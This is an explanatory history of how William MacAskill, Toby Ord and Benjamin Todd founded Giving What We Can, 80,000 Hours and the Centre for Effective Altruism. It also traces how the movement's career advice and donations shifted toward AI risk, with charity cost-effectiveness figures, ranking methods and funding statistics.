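# William MacAskill and the founding of Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism

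## How MacAskill, Ord and Todd founded the three organisations

William MacAskill is a moral philosopher who helped to start effective altruism, the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. Between 2009 and 2012 he co-founded three organisations in Oxford. Giving What We Can asks people to promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours studies which careers do the most good and advises people who want such careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism began as the legal umbrella for both, a charity that could employ their staff. MacAskill was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, which he also co-founded. According to his website, he works there on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can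 do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The founders began with global poverty. Later, much of the money and talent they gathered went into work on AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes catastrophe through loss of human control, misuse or extreme concentration of power. The ideas of existential risk and longtermism underlie this change. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Effective altruists also use the term cause prioritisation for comparing whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk, to decide where more effort does the most good.

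### Giving What We Can

The idea for Giving What We Can came from Toby Ord, an Australian-born philosopher. In 2005, while studying for a degree at Oxford, he chose an essay question on whether we ought to give up a luxury whenever doing so would save someone's life. The obvious answer is yes, which seems to rule out ever having luxuries. Ord read Peter Singer and Peter Unger, philosophers who take that conclusion seriously, and resolved to give away most of his lifetime earnings. Other people wrote to him wanting to do the same. By 2006, according to a joint talk he and MacAskill gave ten years later, Ord wanted an organisation for them, and he spent the next few years trying out versions of the idea on people in Oxford.

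MacAskill, then a graduate student named Will Crouch, met Ord in May 2009. He had spent the previous summer raising money for the aid charity Care International, and was frustrated that few of the many philosophers who accepted Singer's arguments acted on them. In The Life You Can Save's *Getting inspired by cost-effective giving*, he says that he and Ord talked for five hours in the gardens of St Edmund Hall. Ord had promised to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year, and was living on £11,000. His wife, Bernadette Young, was giving away everything above £25,000. Ord also brought up existential risk. MacAskill thought he was "literally insane" on that subject, but was convinced about poverty. He dropped his other projects, helped to set up Giving What We Can and did much of its early research into which charities were cost-effective. The idea was Ord's, but Ord credits MacAskill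 with getting it moving after three years of talk.

Ord made the case in a lecture that he gave many times. In *Taking Charity Seriously*, a version for staff at Google, Ord (2013) starts by looking for a unit for comparing charities. Counting lives saved is not enough, because everyone dies eventually and a life-saving treatment only gives people more time, which can be good or bad. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year in full health or two years at half of full health. A person's QALYs are the area under a curve of their quality of life plotted against age. For someone who would live for 60 years at 70 per cent of full health, raising the quality to 90 per cent adds 60 × 0.2 = 12 QALYs, while ten extra years at 70 per cent add 7. Researchers get the percentages from surveys, for instance by asking people how many healthy years they would accept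 in place of ten years blind. Ord grants that the answers may be off by a factor of two.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) will fund a new drug that costs £20,000 or less per QALY, refuses one that costs more than £30,000, and weighs other considerations in between. At £20,000 per year of healthy life, an hour costs about £2.30, which Ord thinks almost anyone would gladly pay. He then compares that standard with health work in poor countries, using figures from *Disease Control Priorities*, a large compilation of cost-effectiveness estimates. Treating Kaposi's sarcoma, a condition that affects people with advanced AIDS, roughly meets the NHS standard. Antiretroviral drugs are much better value, drugs that stop a pregnant woman passing on HIV are better again, and condoms are better still. Bed nets against malaria are the best value of all, providing nearly 60 QALYs for £1,000. That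 is about £17 per QALY, around a thousand times better value than the NHS requires.

Benjamin Todd, who later ran 80,000 Hours, heard the lecture in 2009 at one of his college chaplain's Wednesday talks. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, he remembered hearing about charities ten times as good as the NHS, then a hundred times, then a thousand. Ord argues that where people give can matter more than whether they give. If a donation would buy 100 QALYs by preventing HIV transmission and 700 through nets, choosing nets over HIV prevention gains 600 QALYs, six times the gain from giving to HIV prevention instead of giving nothing.

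The thousandfold figure is rough. Answering a question at Google, Ord put the average cost of saving a life with nets at about $3,300. If the person saved lives another 60 healthy years, each year costs $55, or about £37 at Ord's exchange rate, and the advantage over the NHS falls to around 550 times (leaving aside the non-fatal malaria that nets also prevent). Ord was willing to settle for a hundredfold advantage. That is enough for his purpose, because any donor can switch charities but few could give a hundred times as much.

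People who take the 10% pledge promise to give at least a tenth of their income, until retirement, to whichever organisations can use it most effectively. They pick the charities themselves and record their giving on an online dashboard. According to Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give*, members answer only to their own conscience and can resign without penalty by filling in a form. Under EA Funds' *Pledge Information*, students and the unemployed give 1 per cent of their spending money until they have a job. People who want to test the idea can take a Trial Pledge of 1 per cent or more for as long as they choose. A forum post titled *Giving What We Can* reproduces the pledge's early wording, from July 2011, which covered only poverty in developing countries. The organisation opened the pledge to all causes in late 2014.

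Accounts of Giving What We Can's launch differ on the date and the founders. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* gives the date as December 2009. But Giving What We Can (2019) celebrated its tenth anniversary on 14 November, and its history page also gives November, which is the better date. The University names Ord and MacAskill as the founders. Giving What We Can's page about who started it also names Young, who was then training as a physician.

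By the launch, 23 people had taken the pledge, including Singer and the development economists Rachel Glennerster and Michael Kremer, who has since won a Nobel prize. Todd was the first to join afterwards. Journalists liked the story but kept telling Ord that nobody else would really do it, while he posted out forms from his dining table. Within a year, by Giving What We Can's count, 64 members had pledged $21 million. That total, about $330,000 per member, was a forecast of what they would give over their careers, not money that charities had received.

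### 80,000 Hours

If one charity can do a thousand times as much good as another, the same should be true of jobs. Todd, a student at Balliol College who had until then cared mostly about climate change, was choosing between finance and a doctorate in climate economics. At a Giving What We Can committee meeting, he mentioned that he was planning a talk on which career does the most good. MacAskill was planning a talk on the same subject, so they wrote one together.

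MacAskill and Todd gave the talk in February 2011 to an audience of 20 to 25. MacAskill took the first half and argued for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. He also said he would give away everything he earned above about £20,000 a year. Todd's half, which he says no one remembered, covered research, government and policy, and advocacy as paths that might do even more good. Recalling the talk from memory eleven years later, Todd estimated that about six of the listeners had changed their careers completely, though he said the number depends on how one counts.

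One of the six, Richard Batty, came up to MacAskill afterwards and told him to start an organisation. Batty, MacAskill, Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade set up High Impact Careers that summer. Todd, who had drifted away for a few months, came back in August or September and took charge. The usual short account, that MacAskill and Todd founded 80,000 Hours, reflects the talk and what came later, but it leaves out Batty, Gibb and Shade.

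The idea of earning to give also predates MacAskill's work. Unger suggested something like it in passing in 1996, and Todd believes that the essayist Brian Tomasik had already written it up in *Why activists should consider making lots of money* (Reducing Suffering). MacAskill gave the idea a philosophical defence. He still called it "professional philanthropy" in *Against common sense* (MacAskill, 2011), and the finished version of his defence is *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013).

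The defence rests on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens because of an action and what would have happened without it. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Which field of law should you go into* (2013), MacAskill illustrates this with a woman who has a heart attack when someone trained in resuscitation is already there. A passer-by who took over would make no difference, because the trained person would have saved her anyway. In career choice, this idea is called replaceability. If you turn a job down, someone else will usually do it, so your impact is only the difference between what you would achieve and what that person would.

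In the 2013 paper, a graduate named Sophie can work for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere, live on $50,000 and donate the rest. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie would save ten lives a week in the job and the runner-up would have saved nine, her taking it saves one extra life a week. Her $100,000 in donations would pay for two charity workers who would not otherwise have had jobs, because whoever took the lucrative post in her place would probably have given little away. She can also donate to the best charity she can find, and switch to another if the evidence changes.

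MacAskill then estimates how much more good a typical graduate would do by donating than by working for a charity, using figures he calls conservative. If an ordinary charity job does 1 unit of good, the person who takes it adds only 0.5, because half of that good would have happened anyway. The donor pays for two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective, which adds 20 units, or 40 times as much.

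Most of that 40 comes from the assumption that the donor finds a charity ten times better than the one that would have hired her. If she could have worked at the better charity herself, the figure drops to 4. MacAskill's reasoning also works only where charities have plenty of good applicants and too little money. If a charity has the money but cannot find the right person, the applicant is worth more than the donation. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, which Ord supervised, Todd (2012) points out a further problem. The runner-up takes another job and displaces someone there, who displaces someone else, so the true effect of Sophie's choice is the sum of the effects along the whole chain.

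80,000 Hours came to agree that it had oversimplified replaceability. In *Our mistakes*, its staff worry that they led some people to wrongly turn down jobs at high-impact organisations. They also reject the idea, suggested by some of their early material, that replaceability makes it all right to take a harmful job in order to donate the earnings.

Todd hated the name High Impact Careers. A helper called Tom noticed that MacAskill had opened a draft paper by telling readers they had about 70,000 hours in their career, and suggested 70,000 Hours as the name. Todd asked a friend, a professor of poetry, who preferred the rhythm of 80,000. Working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years comes to 80,000 hours, and retiring five years earlier makes it 70,000. MacAskill changed the opening of the paper to say 80,000.

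80,000 Hours announced its new name on 22 November 2011, three years after the financial crisis, with a campaign that compared bankers with charity workers. It told readers in its launch text to "Become a banker. An ethical banker", and said that such a person might help ten times as many people as an aid worker. The team built the website in a single night before MacAskill went on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme. The presenter, John Humphrys, objected that by this logic nobody should work for a charity. 80,000 Hours' *Today Show* calls this a misunderstanding. The argument is about what one more person should do, given what everybody else is already doing.

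MacAskill's own post that day, the Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), made bolder claims than his paper. He described a banker who would earn well over £6 million in a career and give half away, and wrote that each of the organisation's members, then just over 40 people, could expect to save more than 10,000 lives. At the $3,300 per life that Ord quoted in 2013, £3 million would save about 1,400 lives.

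A reader posing as a professional hit man replied that every step of the argument applied to him too. If he turned the work down someone else would do it, he would earn more than a banker, and he could fund the best causes. MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that one may cause harm as an unintended side effect of a much greater good, but not as the means to it. A hit man kills to get paid, whereas a banker who does harm would happily earn the same money without doing any. This distinction justifies the banker's work only if the good is much greater than the harm. A later writer on the Uehiro Centre's blog doubted that it was for parts of finance, citing a Wall Street veteran's view that those who packaged mortgages into securities did more damage than all their earnings could repair.

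Todd now considers the campaign a mistake. The press coverage gave the public the impression that 80,000 Hours told people to become bankers, and this lasted until about 2015 or 2016. The coverage also brought in few people who seriously changed their plans. The talks at universities brought in such people, and could have gone ahead without the coverage. Todd insists that the message was always wider than earning to give. MacAskill's later account is slightly at odds with this. In a post reported on the Uehiro Centre's blog, he called the heavy emphasis on earning to give "a marketing strategy", but said the organisation had also believed that a large proportion of people should do it. He had since come to think that only a small proportion should.

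### The Centre for Effective Altruism

Volunteers ran everything until 2012. In the summer of 2011 MacAskill, who was managing director of Giving What We Can, pushed for a charity that could hire paid staff. Michelle Hutchinson and Holly Morgan were intended to be its first employees. Around August the directors decided to put Giving What We Can and the careers project under a single legal entity, with the working title High Impact Alliance.

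They also needed a word for themselves. MacAskill (2014) recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that a person who tried to live this way was called a "super-hardcore do-gooder". The directors brainstormed names, and seventeen people voted on them, including MacAskill, Ord, Todd, Hutchinson, Morgan, Batty, Gibb and Shade. They rejected names including the Rational Altruist Community, the Effective Utilitarian Community, the Alliance for Rational Compassion, the Evidence-based Charity Association and the Big Visions Network. Hutchinson liked "rational altruism", while MacAskill argued for "effective altruism". The Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin.

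MacAskill dated the vote to 5 December 2011 in the 2014 history, but to 3 December in his 2019 book chapter, "The Definition of Effective Altruism". According to an email in the 2014 history, suggestions were due by Sunday evening, with a shortlist to follow. The 5 December date looks more likely, since it was a Monday and 3 December was a Saturday.

The chapter also credits the seventeen with coining the term, which is not quite right. Jeff Kaufman, an early member of the movement, wrote *A Name for a Movement?* (Kaufman, 2012), a post he later updated. It quotes a 2007 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that uses the words "effective altruist". A reader of MacAskill's history found a January 2003 wiki page headed "EffectiveAltruism". Neither use caught on. Yudkowsky commented under the history that saying he had coined the phrase would give him too much credit. In March 2012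 Kaufman was still choosing among eight names for the movement and leaning towards "smart giving".

MacAskill did not intend the term "effective altruism" to catch on. The Centre was meant to be a legal entity with no public presence, and he thought the idea was too abstract to spread. Two acquaintances, Mark Lee and Geoff Anders, disagreed, and he concedes that they were right. 80,000 Hours began using the term on its website in March 2012, and Singer gave a TED talk on effective altruism a year later.

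The Centre's first five employees were due to start in July 2012, which is probably why MacAskill dates its founding to that year rather than to the vote. Hutchinson found them a summer office at her college, Exeter, on a strip of balcony about four metres by ten above a medieval hall. Todd, one of the five, had hesitated between the job, finance and a doctorate. He decided partly by making a deal with Matt Wage, another of the seventeen voters, of the kind Todd's organisation recommended. Wage was choosing between a job at the Centre and one at the trading firm Jane Street. He stood to earn more than Todd would, and Todd seemed better suited to running a new organisation, so Wage went to Jane Street and his donations paid for several of the Centre's staff.

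## How 80,000 Hours came to send people into AI risk work

80,000 Hours began by comparing jobs, most famously banking and charity work. Its staff later came to think that which problem someone works on matters more than which job they take, and may be the biggest factor in how much good their career does. When they compared problems, they ranked AI risk highest.

### How the ranking works

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains the method, which the grantmaker Coefficient Giving devised and 80,000 Hours developed with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Neglectedness depends on how many people, or how much money, already go towards solving it. Solvability, which many effective altruists call tractability, is the share of the problem that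 people would solve by doubling the present effort. Together they give an estimate of what a newcomer adds:

good from one more person = (good from solving the whole problem × share solved by doubling the effort) ÷ number of people already working on it

The number of people already working on a problem matters because a newcomer adds proportionally more to a small field than to a large one, and because the first people into a field usually take the best opportunities. Problems can differ by factors of thousands, so staff score each part on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and then add the scores.

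The inputs in this comparison are illustrative, but the points follow 80,000 Hours' scoring rules.

| | A disease | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Costs 100 million years of healthy life a year: 12 points | Adds 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction: 16 points |
| Neglectedness | 100,000 people work on it: 2 points | 10,000 people work on it: 4 points |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort solves 10%: 6 points | Doubling the effort solves 1%: 4 points |
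| Total | 20 points | 24 points |

One more person working on the disease saves 100 years of healthy life a year, or about two lives. One more person working on AI risk lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, that is worth 800 lives on average, although nearly everyone who did this work would make no difference to whether humanity survived. 80,000 Hours also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. Based on how it converts between healthy years and extinction risk, the four-point gap makes work on AI risk 100 times as valuable as work on the disease, even though the disease kills people every year and is easier to make progress on.

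This lead depends on guesses. The two problems would tie at 20 points if solving the AI problem removed a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction instead of 10 per cent, or if doubling the effort solved 0.01 per cent of the problem instead of 1 per cent. The scores for AI risk come from judgement, because researchers can't run trials of extinction as they can of bed nets. 80,000 Hours says that solvability is typically the hardest part to score and that trade-offs between different measures of scale are extremely uncertain. It also warns that defining a problem narrowly can make it look more pressing. Malaria, for instance, scores better than global health as a whole.

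In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, an article adapted from his 2026 book, Todd also suggests a factor of 100. He thinks work on AI risk is "plausibly" that much more valuable than work on the best global health programmes, because it gets less than 1 per cent as much investment and the stakes are existential. He estimates that about 1,000 people research how to make AI systems do what their developers intend and how to keep control of systems that don't. He says only tens of people work directly on preventing AI from concentrating power. The argument that AI risk is neglected gets weaker if 80,000 Hours succeeds in sending people into the field, because a tenfold increase in the workforce would lower AI risk's score by two points. Todd accepts that AI risk is less neglected than in 2015, and suggests that the right person might now do more good on a stranger problem,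 such as the moral status of digital minds.

### From a ranking to job changes

80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk first since 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected. It was a small organisation then. In 80,000 Hours' oral history, Todd remembers eight or ten people working in a tiny room behind an estate agent's, and a donor on a tour asking whether it was legal. In 2015 the organisation published the first edition of its career guide and went through Y Combinator, a Californian programme for start-ups. 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* has a separate update on the programme.

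80,000 Hours promotes its ranking through several programmes. Articles and podcast interviews introduce a problem and the jobs in it. Readers can apply for a one-to-one call, in which an adviser discusses their plans and may introduce them to people in the field. The job board lists about 5,000 openings a year. Headhunters send hiring managers lists of promising candidates. The comparable figures in 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 start in 2020, too late to show how much Y Combinator contributed.

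| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| Costs | $3.15 million | $6.66 million | $10.38 million |
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Hours of podcast listening | 129,000 | 275,000 | 375,000 |
| Advice calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Clicks on job-board vacancies | 147,000 | 432,000 | 962,000 |

Applications for advice grew faster than the number of calls, from about three per call in 2020 to seven in 2024. Total costs also grew faster than the time people spent with the organisation's content, from about $15 per hour in 2022 to $18 in 2024. This ratio is crude because the costs include advising and the job board but the hours do not. Staff had spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, then cut back when their own analysis found that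 these were not attracting enough promising users for the money.

### The shift to AGI

Although 80,000 Hours ranked AI first, it did not work mainly on AI. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, but its podcast covered many subjects. After Todd stepped down as chief executive in 2022, a long series of interim arrangements made ambitious plans difficult. These arrangements ended in January 2024 with the appointment of Niel Bowerman, who had helped get the Centre for Effective Altruism going.

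In March 2025 the organisation decided to put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* bases the decision on timing. Staff thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so people who moved quickly could still influence them. 80,000 Hours also lacked the staff to cover AI well while covering everything else.

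80,000 Hours therefore planned "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI, and less work on building the effective altruism movement. Old articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently, and the job board would keep listing other jobs but be more selective about them. It would still cover pandemics and nuclear weapons where they overlapped with AI. Staff admitted that they were "taking a bet" and that other causes would become more neglected as a result.

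In July 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel, *AI in Context*, with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. The film had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. Its headhunters used language models to cut the staff time for a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. By the end of the year they had partly reversed this approach. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers late 2025, they decided that a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones, and focused on searches that people ran with AI's help.

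In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls the dangers of advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It still describes itself as cause-neutral, meaning it would change its focus if it changed its mind about which problems are most pressing. It includes language models in its target audience because people now get career advice from them.

Todd's book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, is less definite about dates. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded on 7 May 2026, he sets out three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argues that not everyone should bet on the earliest date, because a senior official has far more influence to use now than a new graduate. A graduate who spends five years learning a skill loses little if AGI comes late, but may miss the critical period if it comes early.

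As of its last update in September 2026, 80,000 Hours' AI careers page, *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, lists nine paths focused on AI, including technical research, policy, security, hardware, grantmaking, advocacy, and work on China. Earning to give, which made the organisation well known, appears in a separate list of other top paths.

Most people can't change jobs to work on AI, and the organisation now has advice for them too. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), published on 25 November, suggests seven projects, beginning with talking frankly to friends and family, posting on social media and contacting elected representatives. Rob Wiblin, the long-time host of the podcast, argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully but do not yet treat it as a top issue. He thinks that if they did, the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence,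 which depends on a few thousand experts and on chips from a handful of factories. His projects need very many people to do a little each, unlike the career guide's approach of giving a few people a lot of influence through specialist jobs.

### How much it changes careers

80,000 Hours reports that 59 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey of effective altruists named the organisation as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. It also reports that 34 per cent named it when asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, second only to personal contacts. It does not give the number of respondents. The survey also leaves out people who read the site but did not join the movement, and some who called 80,000 Hours important might have joined without it. The percentages also don't show how many respondents took jobs on AI risk, since people can join effective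 altruism without doing so.

Placements through the job board are a more direct count. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found positions through it during 2024, including some volunteer projects and grants, and thinks the true number could be up to three times as high. For late 2025, staff surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements. Only 45 of the organisations gave usable answers about their top candidates, and applicants from the board made up 20.8 per cent of those candidates. The organisations' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, as in 2024, though more weak candidates were applying. Organisations that value the board may have been more likely to reply.

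None of these counts measures counterfactual impact. Replaceability applies to these placements too, and the people hired might have found the vacancies elsewhere.

Out of 491 headhunting searches since 2023, 80,000 Hours had learned of 24 placements in which its search made some difference. It says 15 roles in 2025 would probably have stayed empty without its help. Its evidence is that the employers were not considering the candidates, who had not applied by another route. This shows that the employers would probably not have hired those particular people, but not that the jobs would have stayed empty. 80,000 Hours notes in a job advertisement from the summer of 2026 that about half the people hired for roles it searched for were never in its database.

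80,000 Hours staff once seriously tried to estimate how many valuable career changes would not have happened without them. According to the organisation's 2022 review, as quoted by Arden Koehler, who runs the website, they last did this analysis in 2020 and put little weight on the results because response rates and counterfactuals were so uncertain. In the same review, the organisation guessed that each extra member of staff was adding less than the last.

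Neel Nanda was studying mathematics and expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. According to Todd, 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers who helped him find internships. He joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and now leads its mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how AI models work inside. Todd says that many people the organisation advised on AI before 2020 now lead teams, but he does not say how many it advised in all, so a success rate can't be calculated from these cases.

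80,000 Hours turns away most applicants for advice, so it could run a better test of its advice by choosing at random among borderline applicants. A few years later, it could compare the careers of those it advised with those it turned away.

### Whether to concentrate on AI

The best argument for the shift is that if AGI may arrive by 2030, an organisation that treats AI as one option among many will mislead its readers about the biggest change they face in their careers. In a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Koehler wrote that the website did not reflect the chance that AGI would arrive soon, and that a small team had to spend its writing time on correcting this. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined to run the video programme, wanted organisations to act on their beliefs when the evidence changed. One commenter thought it more honest to announce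 a strong view than to give an appearance of openness.

Critics accepted much of this. One, who goes by zdgroff, works on AI full time but still thought that an organisation that attracts people through a general wish to do good should not concentrate so heavily on one cause. Shorter timelines do not by themselves make AI more likely to cause extinction, and ranking extinction above factory farming probably requires giving great weight to future generations. Others replied that people can object to being killed without accepting longtermism. That is a good reason to care about AI risk, but a donor or graduate can't tell from it whether another hour spent on AI does more good than another hour spent on animal welfare.

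The damage to other causes could last. Rocky, a commenter, pointed out that 80,000 Hours had thirteen years of refinement, trust and search rankings that no new adviser could quickly match, and wanted the AI work to have its own name. Specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics would still be needed even if AGI were close. An organiser at the University of Chicago said his group would probably stop sending beginners to 80,000 Hours for advice, and another commenter felt that doing so was now a "bit of a bait and switch". Håkon, another reader, worried that the organisation's credibility could suffer for years if AI levelled off at a stage that was impressive but not transformative.

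Koehler answered that staff were considering a separate site but did not think they had time to build one. They conceded that their audience might shrink, though they hoped to reach older people who had ignored the earlier message. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had chosen to remain open to all causes, said it would help fill the gaps. Most people recommended Probably Good, a smaller careers organisation, as an alternative.

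AI has continued to advance quickly since then, which supports 80,000 Hours' view of timelines. Judging the critics' other worries requires different evidence. If fewer people have entered global health, animal welfare or biosecurity since 2025, and other advisers have not made up the difference, the shift has done the harm the critics feared. Whether it was still worthwhile depends on how many people took useful AI jobs who would not have done so under the old strategy. 80,000 Hours promised to look for signs that the plan was failing, but did not say in its announcement what figure would count as failure.

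### Jobs at AI companies

Much AI safety work now happens inside the companies that build AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research has moved out of universities along with the most advanced models. Advising people to work on AI safety therefore often means advising them to work for a company whose main purpose is to build more powerful AI. 80,000 Hours itself lists AI companies as an example of places where a person could accidentally do a lot of harm.

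In July, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) called on the organisation to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its existing computing power to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Raemon said it had delivered far less and had disbanded the team when its leader, Jan Leike, left. It had also used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it, and several of those who left had said publicly that they had lost confidence in how it would behave as AGI approached. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there if they had a plan and could keep their own judgement, but thought a public job board could not select for such people.

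Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and no longer trusted it to put safety first. But Barnes saw the board as a list of useful jobs, not an endorsement of employers. After the revelations, it had limited OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes argued that even a reckless company should have good security, because the world is better off if its models don't leak. Barnes was claiming that the work itself does good, unlike the old argument for ethical banking, which relied on donations to make up for the work.

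Raemon replied that job titles prove little. Raemon put the chance at 60 per cent that one vacancy for an alignment researcher was really a job making models more capable, with some token language about safety, and asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI mislabelled such jobs. Barnes pointed to the team's description of its work and did not expect it to be a straightforward lie. Raemon thought OpenAI's broken promise on computing power was reason enough not to take its word. Barnes conceded that the warning on the listings was out of date and needed to be more concrete.

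Barnes also said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or changed its stated goal to focus less on safety. Anyone can check both, but a company can publish good research and ignore it when deciding what to release. It would be more informative to know whether safety staff had ever delayed or changed a release over the company's objections. 80,000 Hours already tracks which organisations hire people through its job board, so it could ask those people a few years later whether they still work on safety or have moved to making models more powerful.

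## How donations came to flow to AI risk

Most of the money that now pays for work on AI risk came from a few very rich people, above all Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly another. Ordinary donors who took the 10% pledge supplied little of it. The founders and staff of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, may soon be able to outspend all of these donors, though so far they have given very little of what they have promised.

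### How the pledge opened to other causes

Giving What We Can began as a society to fight poverty in the developing world. By 2013 its 326 members had promised more than $130 million, according to *Giving What We Can*, Oxford's submission about the society to a national research assessment. Ord asked for a pledge because his work on consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge things by their results, had convinced him that long-term commitments matter more than single acts. Someone who decides in advance what share of income to give need not agonise over every purchase, and can spend the rest without guilt.

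A lifelong commitment to one cause is harder to defend, because the donor may later find a better one. By June 2014, Giving What We Can had changed its pledge from fighting poverty in developing countries to helping people there "now and in the years to come". This allowed members to donate to reduce existential risk, since extinction would also harm people in poor countries and their descendants. Around the end of the year, Giving What We Can removed the reference to developing countries, and members now give to whichever organisations can best "improve the lives of others".

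So the pledge already allowed donations to AI risk before it was opened to every cause. *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge*, the staff's case for that second change, is mostly about animals. The staff expected the change to make little difference to people who wanted to safeguard the future, some of whom were already members. Their main reason was growth. Singer and MacAskill both had books on effective altruism coming out within a year, and the staff wanted to offer new readers one concrete thing to do. They thought separate pledges for separate causes would split the movement and force members to leave if they changed their minds about the best cause. Giving What We Can had already tried a second pledge, for people who wanted to start giving after a pay rise, but it only caused confusion.

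A commenter called Gregory strongly opposed the change. He argued that nearly every morally serious person approves of fighting extreme poverty, while animal welfare and existential risk have much less common-sense support. He said a society devoted to fighting poverty attracted people who did not accept the rest of effective altruism, and that these people helped stop the movement becoming insular. He also feared that the poverty work would survive only as a facade. Giving What We Can replied that members who gave to the Future of Humanity Institute cared about poverty too, and that its own research would stay focused on poverty.

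In its *2025 Impact evaluation*, Giving What We Can describes its aim as a world without preventable suffering or existential risk. One version of its list of programmes for donors had 15 on global health and wellbeing, 13 on catastrophic risks such as AI and nuclear war, and 8 on animals.

Members' donations changed much less than the list did. Giving What We Can's researchers sorted donations from 2020 to 2022 by cause, counting only charities and funds that had received more than $500,000.

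| | Donations under a pledge | Other donations |
|---|---|---|
| Human wellbeing | 65% | 43% |
| Animal welfare | 7% | 13% |
| "Creating a better future" | 11% | 15% |
| Several causes, or unknown | 17% | 29% |

AI risk is only part of the third row, so it received less than 11 per cent of pledge money, unless a good deal of the unclassified money also went to it. Most of the money went to human wellbeing. By March 2022, members had given $9.7 million to EA Funds' Global Health and Development Fund and $5 million to a fund run by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that concentrates on global health (University of Oxford, 2022).

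Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that the organisation passed 10,000 pledgers and $500 million in recorded donations in 2025. About 1,100 people took the pledge that year. The $500 million is money already given, whereas the $130 million figure from 2013 was a forecast, equal to about $400,000 per member. The organisation now expects an average new member to give about $100,000 over a lifetime. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that only about 30 per cent of pledgers were still recording donations five years after they started. Members don't have to record what they give, but surveys of those who had stopped recording gave little sign that most were still donating.

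About 20,000 people, with and without a pledge, now together record more than $80 million in donations a year. If the shares in the table still hold, $9 million to $12 million of that goes to "creating a better future", some of which goes to AI risk.

### Moskovitz and Tuna

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism gave small donors another way to fund work on AI risk when it launched EA Funds, which MacAskill announced. EA Funds included a Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many of its grants to individuals who study AI risk or want to start. A committee chooses the grants, so donors don't have to judge the researchers themselves.

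Moskovitz and Tuna give on a larger scale through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It grew out of GiveWell, not MacAskill's organisations, but became the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animals, AI safety and the effective altruism movement.

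Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. These figures come from Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026). By the estimate above, Coefficient Giving gave at least forty times as much to reducing long-term risks as everyone who records donations with Giving What We Can combined.

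Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, disagrees. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he says that global health has for many years received "much more money than AI", but he gives no figures. He may be right about the movement as a whole, since GiveWell also raises large sums from other donors. But for his claim to hold in 2025, those other donors must have given roughly $340 million more to health than to AI, to offset Coefficient Giving's larger donations to AI. The balance may shift back toward health, because Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026.

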